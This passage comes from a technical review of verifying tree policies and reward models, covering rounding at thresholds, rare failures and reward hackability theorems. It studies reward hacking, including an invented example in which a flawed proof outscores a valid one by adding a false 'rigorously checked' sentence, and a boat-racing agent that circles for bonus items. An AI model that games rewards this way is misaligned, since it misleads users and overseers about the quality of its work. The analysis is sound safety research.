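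Alternating between repair and verification always ends with a safe policy if the state space is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. On almost all of the 13 test domains, the repairs made the policies safer without making them worse at reaching their goals. The final verification often ran out of time, so only some of these policies have been proved safe.

### High returns and rare failures

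Developers usually judge a policy by its average return over some test episodes. In cart-pole, this measure should reflect safety well, because the agent earns a point for each step until it fails. König and colleagues picked six tree policies with near-maximal returns, three of them from VIPER, and tried to verify each for 200 steps. All six passed the ten-step check from 2018, but the researchers could not verify any of them for the full 200 steps, and for one policy the proof ended after 27.

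Since an "unsafe" verdict can be false, they also simulated 100 million random starts. Two of the six policies did fail before step 200, but the other four may be safe. One of the two failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts, or about one in eight million. An evaluation on 1,000 episodes would have roughly a one in 8,000 chance of including such a start, and it would take about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Even if every failure lost the full 500 points, failures this rare would lower the average return by only 0.00006.

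The reward here penalises exactly the right event, but the averaging is a problem because it weights each failure by how often it occurs. An average return is therefore good evidence about typical performance but almost no evidence about whether a failure exists. Whether one failure in eight million starts is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is and how often the agent starts. Simulation at this scale can estimate such a rate, at least where episodes take as little compute as on cart-pole.

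### Tree policies beside neural ones

Most policies are neural networks, and the survey that Marzari and colleagues published in July 2026 covers only those. They find that tools for checking single decisions are mature, while proofs over many steps have no standard benchmarks and quickly require too much computation. Only one of the formal methods in their overview handles more than a single step.

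Trees remove one source of error because a verifier can split a box exactly along their thresholds, whereas a network bends the box into a complicated shape that most tools can only enclose. Schilling and colleagues point out a disadvantage of trees. A network that outputs a continuous control signal usually gives similar actions in similar states, so a set of states tends to stay together. A tree can give very different actions on either side of a threshold, and each split adds another set to track. Trees did better in the direct comparisons by Jain and colleagues, but those comparisons used tasks small enough for a complete proof.

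For the environment, trees offer no such advantage. The table shows which parts of each proof are exact.

| Method | Policy's decisions | Environment's motion | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, toy Pong | exact | exact | unlimited |
| Bastani and colleagues, cart-pole safety | exact | approximate, with no bound on the error | 10 steps |
| Schilling and colleagues | exact until a set needs cutting, then enclosed | enclosed | bounded, or unlimited if the sets stop growing |
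| Jain and colleagues | exact for whole numbers | grouped into abstract states | unlimited |
| Schubert and Höller | exact | exact, whole numbers only | unlimited |
| König and colleagues, boxes | exact | enclosed | up to 200 steps |
| König and colleagues, zonotopes | enclosed | exact if linear | up to 200 steps |

Even the entries marked "exact" apply to the equations that the designer supplied. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since real systems drift, are subject to disturbances and differ from their models. One remedy is to use a model that allows more behaviors than the real system has. Jain and colleagues could not express the laser sensors' readings in linear equations, so they let each reading take any value in a range that contains the true one. A proof for this broader model also holds for the real sensors, but the method raises more false alarms.

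A small disturbance can invalidate a safety proof, as the robot leaving the wall shows. Starting at a distance of 1 and a speed of 4, it reaches a distance of exactly 2 just as its speed reaches 5. If its wheels slip by 5%, it reaches only 1.95, which puts it in the forbidden cell. If the designer includes up to 5% slip in the model, the verifier returns this start as a counterexample. Halving the acceleration near the wall restores the proof. To reach a speed of 5, the robot must then begin the step at a speed of at least 4.5, which takes it beyond a distance of 2 even with the slip.

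## What an exact proof leaves unproved

An exact check determines whether a tree, treated as a mathematical function, obeys a given rule. Using the tree to guide an agent involves other steps: a person has to choose the rules, something has to measure the tree's inputs, a computer has to run the tree in rounded arithmetic, and the agent has to turn the resulting scores into behaviour. A correct proof about the tree does not rule out faults in these steps.

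### Features that come from a network

A proof about the tree that Li built for chatbots holds whether or not the tree's input ratings are correct. Those ratings come from a language model, whereas the robot's distance comes from a sensor whose error an engineer can measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this kind of scoring as compression that loses information, so that a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

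Suppose a user asks for a proof, and a tree ranks one answer above another if its helpfulness rating is more than 0.03 higher. That margin is about the width of the band at the top of Li's tree. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|
| A: a valid proof | 3.10 |
| B: a proof with a gap at the key step | 3.05 |
| B, plus "Every step above has been rigorously checked." | 3.20 |

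The tree correctly rates A above the plain version of B. The extra sentence fixes nothing in B, but it raises B's rating by 0.15, which puts B above A. The preference still rises with helpfulness and doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the checks of both properties pass. An agent trained on this reward would learn to add the sentence.

Ruling this out would require a proof about the network. Marzari and colleagues report that exact checks of networks are NP-hard, with a worst-case time that grows exponentially with network size. There is no fixed size limit, because the difficulty also depends on the property and how many inputs it covers. Most tools in their 2026 survey handle fully connected or convolutional networks. The only entry in their table for transformers, the design behind language models, gives sound bounds instead of exact answers, and they rate it as not ready for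 use on policies.

Proofs about a network's code, including its rounding, are harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general program verifiers on 912 such tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also raised 69 false alarms in the same run. ESBMC solved 162 tasks, the most of any tool that made no mistakes in its run. PeSCo wrongly answered "true" on between 10 and 27 tasks, depending on the setup. On this evidence, an exact check of Li's network is not feasible at present.

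Faster tools would not be enough either, because nobody has a formula for when an answer deserves a 3 for helpfulness. A verifier could check narrower statements, for example that adding a particular closing sentence never raises the rating.

The best reply is to include the network's error in the property. If the predicted difference in helpfulness is off by at most 0.5, the verdict in this example is certain whenever the predicted lead exceeds 0.53. The proof then depends on one stated assumption about the network. People can test that assumption, but training may push an agent towards answers unlike those tested. Designers can avoid the problem where simple measurements are enough. In the aircraft study, ordinary formulas computed all 30 features from the simulator's state.

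### Rounded thresholds and rounded sums

Solvers usually treat features as exact real numbers, but many tree libraries store them in 32 bits, which is enough for about seven significant digits. In the robot's original reward, every state with a distance below 2 scores −2 or −1, so a solver proves that no such state scores above −1. If the sensor reports a distance of 1.99999999, a program that stores it in 32 bits rounds it to exactly 2. The test "below 2" then fails, and at low speed the program returns 2 instead of −2.

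The documentation for tidypredict, a tool that turns tree models into database queries, describes a real case in *Float precision at split boundaries*. A model had learned a threshold from a training value of 6.226 but stored it as 6.2259998. In 64-bit arithmetic, an input of 6.226 is above that threshold. The original program rounds the input the same way as the threshold, so the two are equal and the program takes the other branch.

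Libraries also differ in when they round. According to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*, the Python library scikit-learn rounds each input to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, does not specify this step. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* demonstrates the effect with an example built to fail, in which converting a tree of depth 10 changed its predictions by up to 191. Matching the number types at each step reduced the largest difference to 0.00002.

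Measurements rarely happen to fall close enough to a threshold for rounding to matter, but solvers often return such inputs because the nearest counterexample usually lies right beside a threshold. Running the deployed model on a counterexample shows whether the counterexample is real. There is no similar test for detecting a proof that holds in exact arithmetic but fails in rounded arithmetic.

The threshold problem has an exact solution. Because rounding preserves order, testing a rounded input gives the same result as testing the exact input against a slightly different threshold. For the robot, the rounded distance is below 2 exactly when the true distance is below $2 - 2^{-24}$, or about 1.99999994. A solver that uses the second threshold reproduces the program's decisions. Alternatively, the solver can work with the stored bits. *FLInt* (2022) shows how to replace the 32-bit comparisons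 in a random forest with whole-number comparisons that always give the same result. The method was meant to make forests run faster, but it would also suit a solver that handles whole numbers.

Sums need separate treatment because the order of addition affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore also leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that bounds computed for one order of addition can miss the result of another, even if they allow for rounding at every step. To match scikit-learn's order of operations, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE add a forest's outputs first and then divide by the number of trees. A library that divides each output before adding can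 give a slightly different score.

A safety margin covers the rounding error regardless of the order in which the leaf values are added. For 100 stored leaf values between −1 and 1, the rounding error of a 32-bit sum is at most about 0.0006, so if a solver proves that the exact sum never exceeds 4.999, the computed sum never exceeds 5. A margin works for limits on a score, but not for a requirement that two scores be exactly equal.

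Even then, the proof assumes that the program evaluates the tree correctly. Urban and Miné note that under the certification standard for aircraft software, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compiler is certified too. A proof about the compiled program avoids this difficulty. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs started from 239 entry points exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a model of the processor and operating system.

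A program that never crashes can still return the wrong reward. Extending the solver's proof to a compiled tree would require proving that the program returns the same score as the solver's formula on every input. Such a program only compares numbers, follows branches and adds leaf values, so it should be much easier to verify than most software libraries.

### Rules that miss the point

The robot's repaired reward satisfies the rules on distance and speed. It gives its highest score, 2.5, to any slow robot at a distance of 2 or more, including one parked in an empty hall. If the robot's job is to deliver parcels, this reward is useless, but checking the two rules can't reveal that because neither is about parcels.

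A trivial reward model can satisfy many of the properties that solvers can check. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is monotone in every feature, depends on none of them and never exceeds any positive limit. Designers should therefore also require the reward to differ between outcomes, such as by requiring that a completed delivery raise it by at least 5.

Rewards that leave out part of the goal have caused problems in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. It also cites experiments with hand-written substitute rewards, where optimising the substitute led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

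No solver can prove that the list of rules is complete, because that would require a formula for what people want. The aircraft experiments had such a formula only because they used formulas in place of the pilots. A designer can still argue that a missing rule is easy to add once someone notices the fault, and that a solver can help people notice it. A search for the highest-scoring state needs no rule in advance, and anyone shown the parked robot would see that something is missing.

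### A penalty worth paying

The Chase tree penalises most flying below an altitude of 50, though leaf 16 gives some low and high states the same reward. In tests, the agent using this tree still went below 50 in 8 of 500 flights. Bewley and colleagues do not say what caused each violation. Some may be due to leaf 16 and others to the agent's planning, which relied on a learned model of the aircraft's motion and tried only a limited number of ten-step action sequences.

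A perfect planner with a perfect model could break the altitude limit too. Suppose a solver has proved that any state below an altitude of 50 scores at least 3 less than the same state at a safe altitude. Over three steps, the jet can either stay high or dive briefly to gain speed and catch up with the other aircraft.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
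| Dive below 50, then climb | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

The proved rule holds, because the low state in the first step scores 1 and the same state at a safe altitude scores 4. The dive still gets a higher total score, since it loses 3 once and gains 3 twice. The rule compares two states with the same distance and speed, but the dive changes the distance and speed in every later step.

A large enough penalty does bound the sum. Let every allowed state score between $m$ and $M$, and every forbidden state at most $m - K$. A plan of $H$ steps with at least one violation earns at most $(H-1)M + m - K$, and a plan without violations earns at least $Hm$. The safe plan therefore always wins if

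$$K > (H-1)(M-m).$$

In the example, the scores of allowed states run from 4 to 7, so $K$ must exceed 6 and every forbidden state must score below −2. If the low state scored −3, the dive would earn 11 and would not be the best plan. For plans of ten steps, the penalty must exceed nine times the range of the allowed scores. A solver can check this condition on a single tree almost instantly.

A tree learned from preferences will seldom meet this condition. Its leaf values are averages, so none can be lower than the worst trajectory's per-step return, however dangerous the leaf's states are. The designer would have to add the penalty by hand. The argument also assumes that a safe plan exists from every state the agent reaches, and that the agent finds the best plan.

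### When two rewards rank policies differently

The sum over a trajectory depends on how often the agent visits each state. If $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, then the value of the policy is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A proof about a reward tree constrains $R$ and leaves the visit counts open. Skalse and colleagues used this formula to define when one reward can safely stand in for another. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

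$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose the agent receives the reward $R_1$, but people want $R_2$. The two rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ is an improvement under $R_1$ but a loss under $R_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must make a fixed choice to clean or leave each room, but becomes hackable if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, then earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the incomplete reward and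 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

The main theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means that from some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities leads to another policy in the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because $J$ is linear in the visit counts. Unless two nonconstant linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies close to the best possible value, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets.

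One of their illustrations applies to trees because it compares a smooth reward with a step function. Three neighbouring states have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and a tree with one threshold assigns them 0, 1 and 1. From the middle state, moving left or right with equal probability gives an average reward of 0.5 under both. Staying gives 0.4 under the true reward and 1 under the tree. The tree ranks the states correctly, apart from a tie between the top two, but it assigns a higher reward to staying, which is the worse policy.

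Skalse and colleagues found that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable substitute that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that training might never find and losses too small to matter. Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking, and they recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy itself. Later work has looked for more useful conditions:

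- *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one based on how well the two rewards correlate.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies what happens as optimisation gets stronger. Under its conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. If it rises first, there is a single best strength, beyond which more optimisation does harm.
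- *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which a corrected reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the one that is best under the corrected reward and a trusted reference policy.

### What known dynamics would add

An agent like the one in Chase depends on a learned reward and a learned model of its environment, both of which are approximations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem of Skalse and colleagues to environment models. On any set of policies that contains an open set, if the model's ranking of policies differs from the true ranking, the model will rank some pair of policies in the opposite order, unless either the model or the real environment gives every policy the same value.

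The paper also shows how far ahead an agent can plan before such reversals become large. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. The model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

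where the left side is roughly the number of steps that count. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001 it is 101 steps, and with exact dynamics there is no limit. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it does not apply directly to the aircraft.

If the dynamics are known, a solver could also check whole plans. Suppose the equations of motion are linear and the designer has a simple backup policy, such as "level off and hold altitude". An integer program can then search for a starting state and a ten-step plan that breaks the altitude limit and earns at least as much as the backup policy from the same start. If there is none, every plan that breaks the limit earns less than the backup, so the best plan never breaks it. In the three-step example, the search would return the dive, which earns 15 compared with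 12 for the backup. For the Chase tree, the program would need ten copies of the tree for the plan and ten for the backup, or 340 leaves in total, which is small for classifier verification.

The aircraft itself would be much harder to encode. Its state has 37 numbers, the simulator includes air resistance, and several features are angles, so linear constraints could bound the motion but not represent it exactly. The proof would also cover only the best plans, which the agent's limited search may not find.

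Verifying the policy, with the reward left out of the proof, is therefore a better way to guarantee the altitude limit. If the policy is a fixed tree, the reachable-set methods apply. For an agent that plans as it flies, Marzari and colleagues describe shields, which check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones before they take effect. A shield for Chase would reject any action after which the jet could no longer stay above 50, however much reward it would earn. Researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with finitely many states.
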